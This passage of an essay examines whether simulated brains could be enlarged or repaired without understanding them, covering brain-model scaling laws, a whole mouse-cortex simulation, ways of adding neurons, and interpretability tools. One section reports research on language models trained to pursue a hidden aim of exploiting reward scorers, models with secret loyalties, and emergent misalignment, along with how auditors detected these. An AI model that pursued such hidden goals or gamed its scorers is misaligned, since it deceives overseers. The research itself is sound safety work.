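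The table shows how well three kinds of prediction correlated with the recordings. The researchers did not correct these scores for the randomness in neurons' responses, so the scores are not comparable with the higher ones of the group's earlier digital twin.

| Parameters | Next second of activity, from past activity | The same, with the video added | Behaviour, from activity |
|---|---|---|---|
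| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 5 million | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 20 million | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 80 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Making the network bigger than 80 million parameters barely helped, but training it on more recordings did. For instance, a network with 5 million parameters scored 0.18 at forecasting from past activity after training on eight mice, and 0.22 after training on the full set. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data, rather than of size or computing power, limits such models.

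This is surprising given the amount of data. The version with 80 million parameters was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times Chinchilla's ratio. For a language model of that size with that many tokens, the formula above gives an error of 0.86 from size and 0.17 from data, so a bigger network would help much more than extra text. Tokens from a mouse probably contain less new information than tokens of text, because many neurons respond to similar things, consecutive measurements are similar, and the mice were all watching a screen with their heads fixed.

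Willeke and colleagues hope that richer recordings might lead to sudden new capabilities, as they say small reductions in error have done for language models. This hope rests on an analogy, and extra data has so far brought modest gains. They concede that large transformers are hard to interpret, but opacity was not the obstacle they found, since they could improve their model without being able to explain it.

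However, enlarging a model of a mouse does not in itself make the simulated mouse cleverer, and training the model on recordings of the real mouse works against improving it. Suppose a mouse takes the correct turn in a maze on 70% of trials. A model that gives the correct turn a probability of 70% has an average error of 0.61, measured by cross-entropy, as for language models. A model of an improved mouse, which gives the correct turn a probability of 99%, has an error of 1.39. Since training reduces this error, further training on the recordings would make the improved mouse worse at the maze.

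Language models start with the same problem, since they learn to imitate text that people wrote. Companies get around it by training the models further, rewarding correct answers in mathematics or programming. An engineer could also train a brain model to solve mazes, but it might then become less like a brain.

### Better performance without a closer match

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, studied how similarity to a brain changes as networks get more training on a task. They trained more than 600 networks to classify images, varying the size of the network and the number of images. They then measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in four visual areas of monkeys, and how closely its mistakes matched the mistakes that primates make. A score of 1 is the best possible. The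 fitted curves were

similarity to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16
similarity to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. With 10¹⁹ operations, the curves give 0.42 for neurons and 0.39 for behaviour. With a thousand times more, they give 0.46 and 0.60. If the curves continue to hold, enough computation would bring the match to behaviour close to perfect, but the match to neurons would never pass 0.48. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the networks would become better simulations without becoming better emulations.

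Adding training images improved the match to the brain more than adding parameters did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that someone with ten times the computing power should use about five times as many images and a network only twice as large. The kind of image also mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match.

In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that as networks had become more accurate at recognising objects, they had become worse models of the inferotemporal cortex, an area important for that task. Gokce and Schrimpf note that this study covered only one area. In their own networks, which they trained under controlled conditions, the match to the brain levelled off rather than declined. Neither result suggests that engineers can make a simulated brain more accurate just by improving its performance on a task.

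In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) expect that scaling artificial neural networks may keep improving their predictions without leading to the brain's mechanisms. Engineers increase a network's capacity by adding parameters, data and computing power, and accept whatever weights reduce the error. In biology, capacity grows under the constraints of evolution and development, and the result depends on the steps that came before. For example, the vertebrate eye has its light-sensitive cells behind layers of other neurons, an inherited layout that evolution kept. An engineer training a network to see has no reason to arrive at the same layout. Serre and Pavlick therefore suggest building constraints like those of evolution and development into the networks.

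This fits the plateau, but the constraints researchers have tried so far have not raised it. Networks that process every part of an image in the same way, as the visual system roughly does, resembled monkey neurons fairly well even before training. Other designs caught up when trained on enough images, and all of them levelled off at about the same degree of resemblance. Constraints closer to how real brains develop might work better.

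Engineers could also train a network on a task and on brain recordings together, in the hope that the recordings keep it close to the brain or help it learn faster. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out a theory of the second benefit. They define an exchange rate, ρ, by

error(n brain samples, t task samples) = error(0 brain samples, t + ρn task samples)

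If 1,000 brain samples reduce the error as much as 200 extra examples of the task, ρ is 0.2. In their simplified model, in which all relationships are linear, the rate falls as brain samples accumulate. When both kinds of data are plentiful, the total value of the brain samples approaches a ceiling:

greatest value, in task samples = σ²(d − k)² / (d·m²)

The input has d dimensions, and the recorded brain activity responds to k of them. σ² is the amount of noise in the task's answers, and m measures how much the task depends on what the recorded activity does not reflect. Suppose d is 1,000, k is 100 and σ² is 1. If m is 0.1, even unlimited recordings are worth no more than 81,000 examples of the task. If m is 0.5, the limit is 3,240 examples, which is little help to someone who already has a million.

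According to Lewis and colleagues, brain data helps a network learn which features of the input to ignore. If a feature has no effect on the brain's activity, it probably doesn't matter for the task. Their theory leaves out most of the complexity of real brains, but it agrees with experiments in which brain data improved networks only modestly. Some of those gains may have come from a general steadying effect that random noise could also provide.

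This is discouraging for people who want brain recordings to help a network outperform the brain. A task that a brain does badly may depend on things the brain ignores. If so, m would be large, and the recordings would help least with the tasks where the network is supposed to do better.

### Simulating a bigger animal

Simulating a bigger animal is a different problem, because researchers can use a real brain as the target. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle, Japan's University of Electro-Communications and other institutions presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron consisted of several interacting compartments, and one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

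Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse cortex, so the team generated the wiring from databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions. The simulation also left out plasticity. It was a considerable feat of computing, and the team didn't need to know how the cortex works to build it. The simulation had the size and general layout of a mouse cortex, but that is far from showing that it sees or learns as a mouse does.

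Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than computing power does. If every neuron has 5,000 synapses and the computer needs ten bytes for each synapse, then storing the synapses takes 50,000 bytes per neuron.

| Simulated brain | Memory for the synapses | Processors with 80 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
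| Fruit fly (50 million synapses) | 0.5 gigabytes | 1 |
| Mouse (70 million neurons) | 3.5 terabytes | 44 |
| Human (86 billion neurons) | 4.3 petabytes | About 54,000 |

A second difficulty is communication between the thousands of processors that a simulated brain is spread over. When a neuron fires, the program has to send a signal to thousands of other neurons, many of them stored on other processors, before it can simulate the next moment. Adding processors provides more memory but also increases this communication.

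Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of data as more fundamental. Researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and in large brains they expect to be able to map far more neurons than they can record. Mapping is also expensive, although the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and more complicated.

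Most of the difficulty of making a simulated brain larger or more capable has nothing to do with opacity. Even if we understood a brain perfectly, we would still need to scan its synapses to find out what they contained, and we would need enough storage for the data.

Opacity makes the other problems worse, because nobody knows which details a simulation can leave out. If a theory showed that a synapse needed two bytes instead of ten, the human brain in the table would fit on about 11,000 processors. Researchers would also know which molecules to look for before they destroyed a brain by scanning it. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting every kind of data possible from worms, zebrafish and flies to establish which details a faithful emulation needs. These experiments could replace a good deal of theory, although the answers may not carry over to mammals. Most neurons in *C. elegans*,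 for instance, do not fire the spikes that human neurons rely on.

The premise is weakest for this kind of enlargement, because builders of a mouse emulation can copy a mouse's brain rather than work out what a fly's brain would be like with 500 times as many neurons.

### Emulation as a method that doesn't extend

Nobody can copy a brain that is cleverer than any existing brain. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether emulation could still lead to one. He called a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argued that if people create human-level AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method to create AI more intelligent than any human.

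Chalmers thought that machine learning was probably extendible, meaning that improving the method would produce more intelligent systems. He thought biological reproduction and brain emulation were not obviously extendible. Getting better at reproduction does not lead to cleverer babies, and improving an emulation makes it more accurate rather than cleverer. A perfect emulation of Ana, the woman with the faulty simulated hippocampus, would be exactly as clever as Ana.

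Chalmers's argument supports a weaker claim than the premise about enlargement. He concluded only that emulation must be combined with something else, such as faster hardware, large groups of emulations or direct changes to the emulated brain. Some of these don't require an explanation of how the brain works.

If Ana's emulation ran ten times faster than her brain, it could do a year's thinking in about five weeks. Engineers could also copy the emulation. If Ana has a 2% chance of solving some problem in a day, and the copies' attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 copies will solve it that day. The attempts would not be fully independent, because the copies have the same knowledge and habits. And if the problem is beyond Ana's abilities, as algebra is beyond a mouse's, neither running faster nor adding copies would be enough.

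Trial and error might change what the brain itself can do. Steven Byrnes is surely right that flipping random bits in an emulation would mostly break it, but engineers could vary broad settings, such as how easily one type of cell fires or how strongly one chemical signal acts. If there are 200 such settings, and each can go up or down a little, there are 400 single changes and 79,600 combinations of two. If one test takes a day, a thousand copies could try them all in 80 days. Psychiatrists have made progress in a similar way. John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and the drug came into wide use long before anyone could explain well how it works.

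One objection is that if simple changes made brains better, evolution would probably have made them already. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they point out that evolution had to make trade-offs that may no longer apply. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, but an emulation doesn't have to be born, and electricity is easier to obtain than food was for most of human history. Enlargement is therefore one of the more plausible improvements for evolution to have missed. A more serious, moral objection is that if an emulation is conscious, every failed trial could produce a confused or suffering person.

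Evolution also provides the best evidence that a brain can grow without anyone understanding it. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in volume over about three million years. Biologists have since produced a smaller increase in mice by giving them ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans that makes certain stem cells in the developing brain divide more. In a 2021 study, these mice grew up with a larger neocortex and performed better on some tests of flexible memory. The researchers knew what the gene did to stem cells, but they did not have to specify where any new synapse should go, because the synapses formed as the brain developed.

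But evolution and the mouse experimenters both changed the instructions for growing a brain, and each new brain then developed and learned from the beginning. AI companies do much the same when they train a larger language model from scratch. Engineers who could simulate a brain's development from the embryo could try this too, which would make emulation extendible. They would need a model of how genes and molecules build a brain, which is far beyond current projects. The result would also be a new person, so this would not help Ana if she wants to improve her own memory.

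### Adding neurons to a finished emulation

Suppose Ana's engineers have repaired her simulated hippocampus and now want to double its neurons so that she can remember more. They must decide what the new neurons should connect to, how strong those connections should be, and how they should change when Ana learns.

The safest start is to copy each existing neuron along with its incoming connections, and then halve the strength of every outgoing connection. If a neuron fires 10 times a second and its connection to the next one has a strength of 0.8, the next neuron receives

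10 × 0.8 = 8

After the copying, it receives

10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4 = 8

Ana's behaviour doesn't change, and the engineers don't need to know what any of the neurons do. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens used this trick in *Net2Net* (2015) to widen artificial networks they had already trained.

A problem arises when Ana learns. Suppose an experience strengthens each active synapse by 0.1. In the original, the synapse's strength rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the next neuron's input rises from 8 to 9. In the enlarged version, both connections rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the input rises from 8 to 10. The enlarged Ana learns twice as much from the same event, so a single vivid experience could overwrite older memories. The engineers can correct this by halving the size of each change.

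That correction would be wrong, however, if the experience strengthened each synapse by a fixed percentage. If the increase is 10%, the original connection goes from 0.8 to 0.88, and the two copies go from 0.4 to 0.44 each, which also adds up to 0.88. No correction is needed, and halving the change would make Ana learn too slowly. So the engineers have to know which rule her synapses follow. This requires some explanation of her brain, but much less than explaining everything stored in her hippocampus, because the same rule may apply to millions of synapses. Lillicrap and Kording distinguish the rules of learning from the things learned, and enlargement seems to depend more on the rules.

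Copying neurons also doesn't by itself add room for memories. In one of the simplest mathematical models of memory, a network of N neurons can store about 0.14 × N random patterns, so going from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 should raise the capacity from about 140 patterns to 280. But a copied neuron with the same inputs and the same rule always does what the original does, so the network behaves as if it still had 1,000 neurons. The engineers have to make the copies slightly different and let their behavior diverge. Chen and colleagues did this by adding a little noise and then continuing to train their networks on labeled images. Ana's hippocampus has no labels, so it would have to learn from her later experiences using its own learning rules.

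The engineers could instead add blank neurons, whose outgoing connections start at zero, and let the brain recruit them as it learns. Something like this happens naturally in mice, whose hippocampus keeps producing neurons in adulthood. In 2011 Amar Sahay and colleagues used a genetic change to help more of these new neurons survive, and the mice became better at telling similar places apart. Ana, who had trouble separating two events at the same lake, might benefit from that. But in 2014 Katherine Akers and colleagues found that increasing the number of new neurons *after* mice had formed a memory made them more likely to forget it, probably because the new connections disturb the circuits that hold old memories. All of Ana's existing memories would be older than her new neurons, so the enlargement could damage those memories.

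The engineers could prevent some of this by freezing the old synapses. Her old memories would then be safer, but she could no longer revise them when she learned something new about the events.

Engineers who add neurons must also choose how many connections each one gets. If the original has a million neurons with 1,000 synapses each, it has a billion synapses. Doubling the neurons gives two billion synapses if each neuron still has 1,000, but four billion if each connects to the same share of the others as before. In the second case, every neuron receives twice as many signals. Brain circuits also depend on a close balance between excitation and inhibition. If a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, the difference is 5. Adding 10% more excitatory connections without adding inhibitory ones raises the difference to 15. If this happened in many neurons at once, it could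 cause something like a seizure. Real brains have mechanisms that adjust for such changes over hours or days, but an emulation would have them only if its builders had included them.

Unlike the mouse experimenters, Ana's engineers could give the same experiences to an enlarged Ana and an unchanged copy, then compare the two. If brains are chaotic, as Sandberg and Bostrom suspect, even identical copies would diverge after the slightest disturbance, so the engineers would need many copies of each kind to separate the effects of the new neurons from chance. To find out how the change affects a lifetime of memories, they would have to run those copies through many simulated years.

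## What interpretability research can recover

Ana's engineers could try to work out what the new neurons do by examining the enlarged network directly, instead of running copies of her emulation for years. The last premise of the argument from opacity is that nobody will learn to interpret networks this way in time. Most research on this problem, called mechanistic interpretability, concerns language models, but neuroscientists have begun to use the same tools on models of the brain.

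### Features and circuits

Looking at what each unit responds to is usually not enough to interpret a language model, because a typical unit responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more features than it has units, so each feature is a pattern across many units, and these patterns share units.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these patterns. It is a small network that engineers train on the activations of a larger one. Let a be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder has a set of patterns d₁ to dₙ, usually several times as many as there are units, and computes a strength for each:

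zᵢ = f(wᵢ · a + bᵢ)

where *f* turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the patterns:

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts the patterns and weights to reduce

loss = |a − â|² + α × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The other term grows with the total strength of the features, so training pushes most strengths to zero. α sets the balance between the two terms.

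Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and the patterns include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly by combining (1, 0) at strength 3 with (0, 1) at strength 4, or by using (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single pattern, so training favours the single pattern. The loss is lowest at a strength of 4.95, because reducing the strength slightly from 5 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. Many newer versions avoid this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features.

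Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common, or ask a language model to do so. To score the description, they give it to a language model and measure how well the model can pick out other inputs that activate the feature.

Features show what a network represents, but not how it gets from its input to its output. For that, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units or features that together produce a particular behaviour. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, traced one in a small language model trained on children's stories. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability, built up a circuit step by step, and checked it with two ratios:

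faithfulness = P(eat | only the circuit active) ÷ P(eat | whole model)
completeness = P(eat | circuit silenced) ÷ P(eat | whole model)

A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A circuit of eleven neurons scored 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.2 for completeness. On their own, these neurons gave "eat" a probability of about 93%, but the rest of the model still gave it about 20%, so other parts of the model can also produce the answer.

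Some of the 11 neurons respond to words such as "for" and "something", others to hunger or to a named character, and the later ones promote verbs, especially "eat". To test this reading, Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation. The model became much less likely to predict "eat" and more likely to predict verbs such as "spin" and "wonder". They also looked for circuits behind 15 other predictions. In 14 cases they found one with at most 50 neurons and a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12.

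This is an unusually easy case because researchers designed the model to be readable. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time, which forces neurons to specialise. Descriptions of its neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing scores 0.5.

Since the real neurons of this model are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also test whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. They gave it the right number of features and of active features. Even so, the closest feature to each real neuron pointed, on average, about 62° away from it, where 0° would be a perfect match. A transcoder, a related tool that learns how a layer turns its input into its output, came within about 45°. These results are a reason to be cautious about what such tools find in a simulated brain when the answer can't be checked.

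### Reading models of the brain

Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, put a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. POYO+ infers what a mouse was seeing or doing from its neural activity, which is the reverse of what a digital twin does. It is therefore not a simulated brain, but engineers could read a trained brain model in much the same way.

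Near its output, POYO+ summarises the recording in 64 numbers. The autoencoder rewrote these as 192 features, and the best version kept 20 active at a time. The table shows how much this reduced accuracy when the mice watched drifting stripes and when the network had to predict their running speed.

| Prediction | POYO+ alone | With the autoencoder | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the stripes (8 options) | About 45% | Above 40% | 12.5% |
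| Temporal frequency of the stripes (5 options) | About 45% | Above 40% | 20% |
| Running speed (R²) | About 0.57 | About 0.52 | – |

In return, the features were more selective. A typical one of the original 64 numbers responded to about 90% of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency, while a typical feature responded to 40%. Some features were associated with one of two types of inhibitory neuron, called VIP and SST, although nobody had trained POYO+ to tell them apart.

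When Freeman and colleagues then silenced the features tuned to one direction, POYO+ became much worse at recognising that direction and hardly worse at the others. This is good evidence that the modified network uses those features. When they silenced features associated with SST neurons, the accuracy of identifying SST neurons fell from 73% to 56%, while the accuracy for VIP neurons was unaffected. This result is weaker because a separate classifier identified the cell types. It shows that the features carry information about cell type, but POYO+ may never use it. Some features also mixed the two cell types, which is probably why the accuracy did not fall further.

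The autoencoder sits just before the last step, where POYO+ uses simple weighted sums to turn its 64 numbers into an answer. So the features show what information is present at that point, but not how the network extracted it from the recordings.

Researchers have got further with the retina. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) examines a three-layer network trained to predict how salamander ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, respond to natural scenes. The network also reproduces some odd effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli. For example, if a light flashes regularly and then skips a flash, ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time they would have responded to the missing flash, so the burst comes later when the flashes are further apart.

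To find out how the network does this, Tanaka and colleagues divided its response into contributions from the 10,368 units of its first layer. They imagined fading the stimulus in from a blank screen and added up each unit's effect on the output along the way. For an output f(2a − b) with a = 3 and b = 2, the method gives contributions of 6 from a and −2 from b, which sum to the output, 4. The network has only eight types of first-layer unit, repeated across the image, and a flash that fills the screen affects every unit of a type equally, so they could reduce the 10,368 contributions to eight, only three of which mattered.

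One of the three was an OFF pathway, which responds to dimming and produced the small responses to the ordinary flashes. The other two were ON pathways, which respond to brightening, and they produced the burst. One ON pathway adds up several recent flashes, so it contributes more when the flashes come quickly, and its effect peaks early. The other responds only to the last flash and peaks late. Faster flashes therefore make the burst come earlier. One earlier theory explained why the start of the burst moves but not why its peak does, and another relied on oscillations that later recordings did not find.

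This is the kind of explanation that the argument from opacity requires, since it lets us predict what would happen if someone changed a part. *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by many of the same researchers, also traces the burst to three pathways, but identifies them differently, as two OFF and one ON. A small model with only these three pathways reproduced the main features of the effect. The two papers may have analysed differently trained networks or assigned the labels differently. Either way, a physiologist would have to test both circuits in a real retina.

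The later paper also revised the explanation for why stronger flashes produce earlier responses. Tanaka and colleagues had attributed this to a slow ON pathway cutting short a fast OFF pathway. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that inhibition within each pathway can also produce the effect. This explanation fits the biology better, because the OFF pathway of a real retina still shows the effect when a drug blocks the ON pathway.

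Their strongest evidence comes from neurons the network was not trained on. They took recordings of 43 interneurons, the cells between the retina's light receptors and its ganglion cells, from other retinas and found the most similar network unit for each. The matches were about as close as the best matches between one recorded interneuron and another, and they persisted when the researchers retrained the network from different random weights. Similar responses do not prove that a unit and an interneuron do the same job, and the network has only 16 types of unit, while a retina has more than 50 types of interneuron. Still, no other trained brain model discussed here has a better claim to resemble the brain internally.

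The retina was a favourable place to start because it has few layers and researchers knew roughly what to look for from decades of experiments. Studying a network, however, can't reveal a mechanism that its training didn't require. For example, a real retina can distinguish an object's movement from the movement of the whole scene, but the model could do this only after researchers trained it on retinal responses to films of swimming fish.

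### Models small enough to read

If large networks are hard to read, researchers can try to use small ones instead. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory studies the macaque visual area V4, whose neurons respond to colours, textures and curves. He explains in *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, from The Public's Radio, that people understand current AI systems about as poorly as they understand the brain. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, he and his colleagues trained large models that predicted V4 responses more than 30% better than competing models. They then compressed their models into much smaller ones.

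An early version of the work, a 2023 preprint, reported that the small models predicted about as well as the large ones, which means much of the original networks' size was unnecessary. It also described how one small model detects dots, a process the researchers could follow step by step. But each small model predicts only one neuron's responses to pictures. A simulated visual cortex made of millions of such models might be understandable neuron by neuron and still be opaque as a whole, much as a person can follow every multiplication in a large network without seeing what the network does.

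In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted even smaller recurrent networks, with only one to four units, to the choices of individual animals and people in six kinds of learning task, in which the subject learns by trial and error which option is rewarded. The networks often predicted choices better than the standard models in psychology, and about as well as much larger networks.

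A standard model might update the value *v* of an option after a reward *r* by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

v ← v + 0.2 × (r − v)

If *v* is 0.5 and the subject receives a reward of 1, *v* rises to 0.6. A one-unit network also keeps a single number, but can learn any smooth rule for updating that number. Researchers can plot the rule as one curve for each possible outcome and see the whole strategy at once. Some curves showed that how much a subject learned from a reward depended on what it already preferred.

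The tiny networks lose almost no accuracy because the tasks are so simple. A few numbers are enough to track which of two levers has recently produced more rewards, but they could not hold a person's memories. Small models are therefore a good way to explain particular abilities, and Ana's engineers might learn from them what a healthy circuit should do, but the models can't replace the simulation that needs repair.

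### Finding and fixing faults in language models

Language models offer the best evidence on whether these tools help with debugging, because researchers can plant a fault in one and test whether others can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the systems that score AI answers. Four teams then looked for the aim without being told what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

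The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but the teams could also search the training data for clues. So the experiment shows that more access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from examining the network itself.

A larger comparison in 2026 was less favourable. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. They gave an AI investigator different tools for discovering the behaviours. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that simply sent the model a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that performed well on their own were of little use to the investigator, which had to interpret their output.

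Methods that don't look inside a model have also done well at changing its behaviour. In a 2025 benchmark called AxBench, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried to make language models include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method of adjusting the activations, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. That year a team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting harmful requests. The classifier also uses the activations, but it needs labelled examples and explains very little.

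The most encouraging case involves emergent misalignment, in which retraining a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave generally. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's features before and after such retraining and found that one, associated with morally questionable characters, had become much more active. Strengthening this feature in a well-behaved model caused misbehaviour, and suppressing it in a misaligned one reduced misbehaviour. In some cases the feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the team found nothing wrong in behavioural tests at that level.

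Examining a model's internals can therefore give early warning of a fault that outside tests miss, and suggest its cause. The repair did not require this, though, because training on a few hundred harmless examples largely fixed the model.

Varied prompts work well on language models because anyone can ask a question in words and read the answer. Ana's engineers could question her emulation in the same way, but engineers with a simulated fly could not, so looking inside might be relatively more valuable for the fly.

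### Where the methods fail

A tool for repairing simulated brains should give consistent results, and sparse autoencoders often do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting weights, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary. This is a problem for finding one person's memories, many of which would be rare features.

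Features can also have gaps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S that doesn't respond to "short", because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. An engineer who silenced the S feature to see what it does would get a misleading answer.

*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) argues that better tuning will not fix this instability. The loss function rewards short, accurate descriptions of one layer's activations, regardless of how the network produced them or what later layers do with them. In the example with activations (3, 4), training selects the single pattern because its description is shorter, even if the network uses the other two.

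Dhor and Chen propose looking for something that does not depend on the method. They treat a network's layers as successive moments in time and calculate numbers that describe how activity grows or shrinks from layer to layer. They prove that, under certain assumptions, anyone with enough data will recover the same numbers, and that a hundred times more data makes the error about ten times smaller. But the patterns associated with these numbers were worse than a standard statistical summary at predicting what happens when part of a language model is silenced. They conclude that what can be reliably identified in a network differs from what people can easily read.

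The scores researchers use to judge features can also be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. The random copies had no learned mechanisms to find. Yet in many cases, especially with the larger models, descriptions of their features scored about as well as descriptions of the trained models' features.

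A likely reason is that even a random network passes on some of the structure of its input. If a feature responds only to the word "lake", a language model will describe it accurately, even though the network has done nothing interesting with the word. Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few. Researchers who interpret simulated brains could also compare them with randomised copies, much as fly modellers compare a real connectome with a shuffled one.

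The Transmitter describes another failure, in which a simplified account of a network's activity matches its behaviour on familiar data but not on new data. Suppose Ana's engineers find that two patterns explain 98% of the activity in her simulated hippocampus while she is alert. A third pattern, almost inactive until then, might control recall when she is drowsy, so a summary based on the first two could fail to predict what she remembers in that state.

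Finally, the number of interventions needed to find a circuit grows exponentially in the worst case, even for approximate accounts, according to The Transmitter. The circuit for "eat" shows that a circuit can sometimes be found without an exhaustive search. At most about 400 neurons can fire on that ten-word prompt, and they form around 9 × 10²⁰ different sets of 11. Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons first, which quickly led to a set that worked, but they can't rule out that a quite different set works as well. That may be acceptable for a repair, which needs one part that fixes the fault, but it is a problem for anyone who needs to know everything a change will affect.

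### From features to mechanisms, and from models to brains

These failures have led some researchers to ask what they can justifiably claim from each kind of evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), a proposal, draws on the history of neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same question for decades. The table lists the steps it distinguishes.

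| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A unit or feature responds to something | It is a candidate for explaining the behaviour | Whether single units, features or whole populations are the right level |
| A classifier can read some information from the activity | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Silencing a part changes the behaviour | The part matters | What the part does |
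| Several targeted changes have the effects that a proposed role predicts | The part plays that role | How the parts depend on one another |
| Combined changes reveal those dependencies | An account of how the parts are organised | Whether it holds in other networks and conditions |
| The same organisation recurs across networks and conditions | A stable mechanism in the models | Whether the brain works that way |

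Hu and colleagues add that the method of measurement affects every step, and that researchers may need to revise earlier steps. An experiment on zebra finches shows why silencing a part does not reveal its function. The birds' singing broke down at once when researchers briefly silenced one brain region, but it recovered after they permanently destroyed that region. The brief silencing had probably disturbed other regions that depended on its signals.

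Combined changes can reveal more, as in a study of mice preparing to move. An area in each half of the brain keeps the plan active during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

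By this standard, the cell-type evidence shows only that POYO+ contains information about cell types, while the evidence about stripe direction shows that certain features matter. The retina papers go further, because they propose a role for each pathway and show that three pathways together can produce the effect. But the two papers give conflicting accounts of the pathways, so they have not yet shown that a single account holds across networks.

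Most of these steps close the gap between features and the model's own mechanism, but the gap between the model's mechanism and the brain's remains, and Sullivan's point about link uncertainty applies there. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, illustrate how wide this second gap can be. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image-recognition networks and compared the features with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they found the feature with the most similar activity. The best match had a correlation of 0.76, but the average was about 0.24, so the best feature typically accounted for about 6% of the variation in a voxel's activity. Features for faces tended to match areas that respond to faces. But two systems shown the same photographs can respond to the same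 things through different mechanisms, and Mao and colleagues did not intervene in either system.

Engineers repairing a simulated brain mostly need to know how the features they find relate to the model's mechanism, and they can test this by silencing as many combinations of parts as necessary. If they also want to know what the repaired part should be doing, they need to know how well the model matches the brain. That requires experiments on living brains, which are much harder to repeat.

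To enlarge a simulated brain, engineers mainly need to know whether its mechanisms stay the same as it grows. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across language models of different sizes, even when different components carried it out. If the same were true of simulated brains, engineers could study a circuit in a small one and have some idea of what it would do in a larger one. The studies covered simple tasks, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence received something, and the larger models had been trained from scratch. Nobody has yet tested whether algorithms stay consistent when engineers add neurons to a network whose existing memories must be kept.
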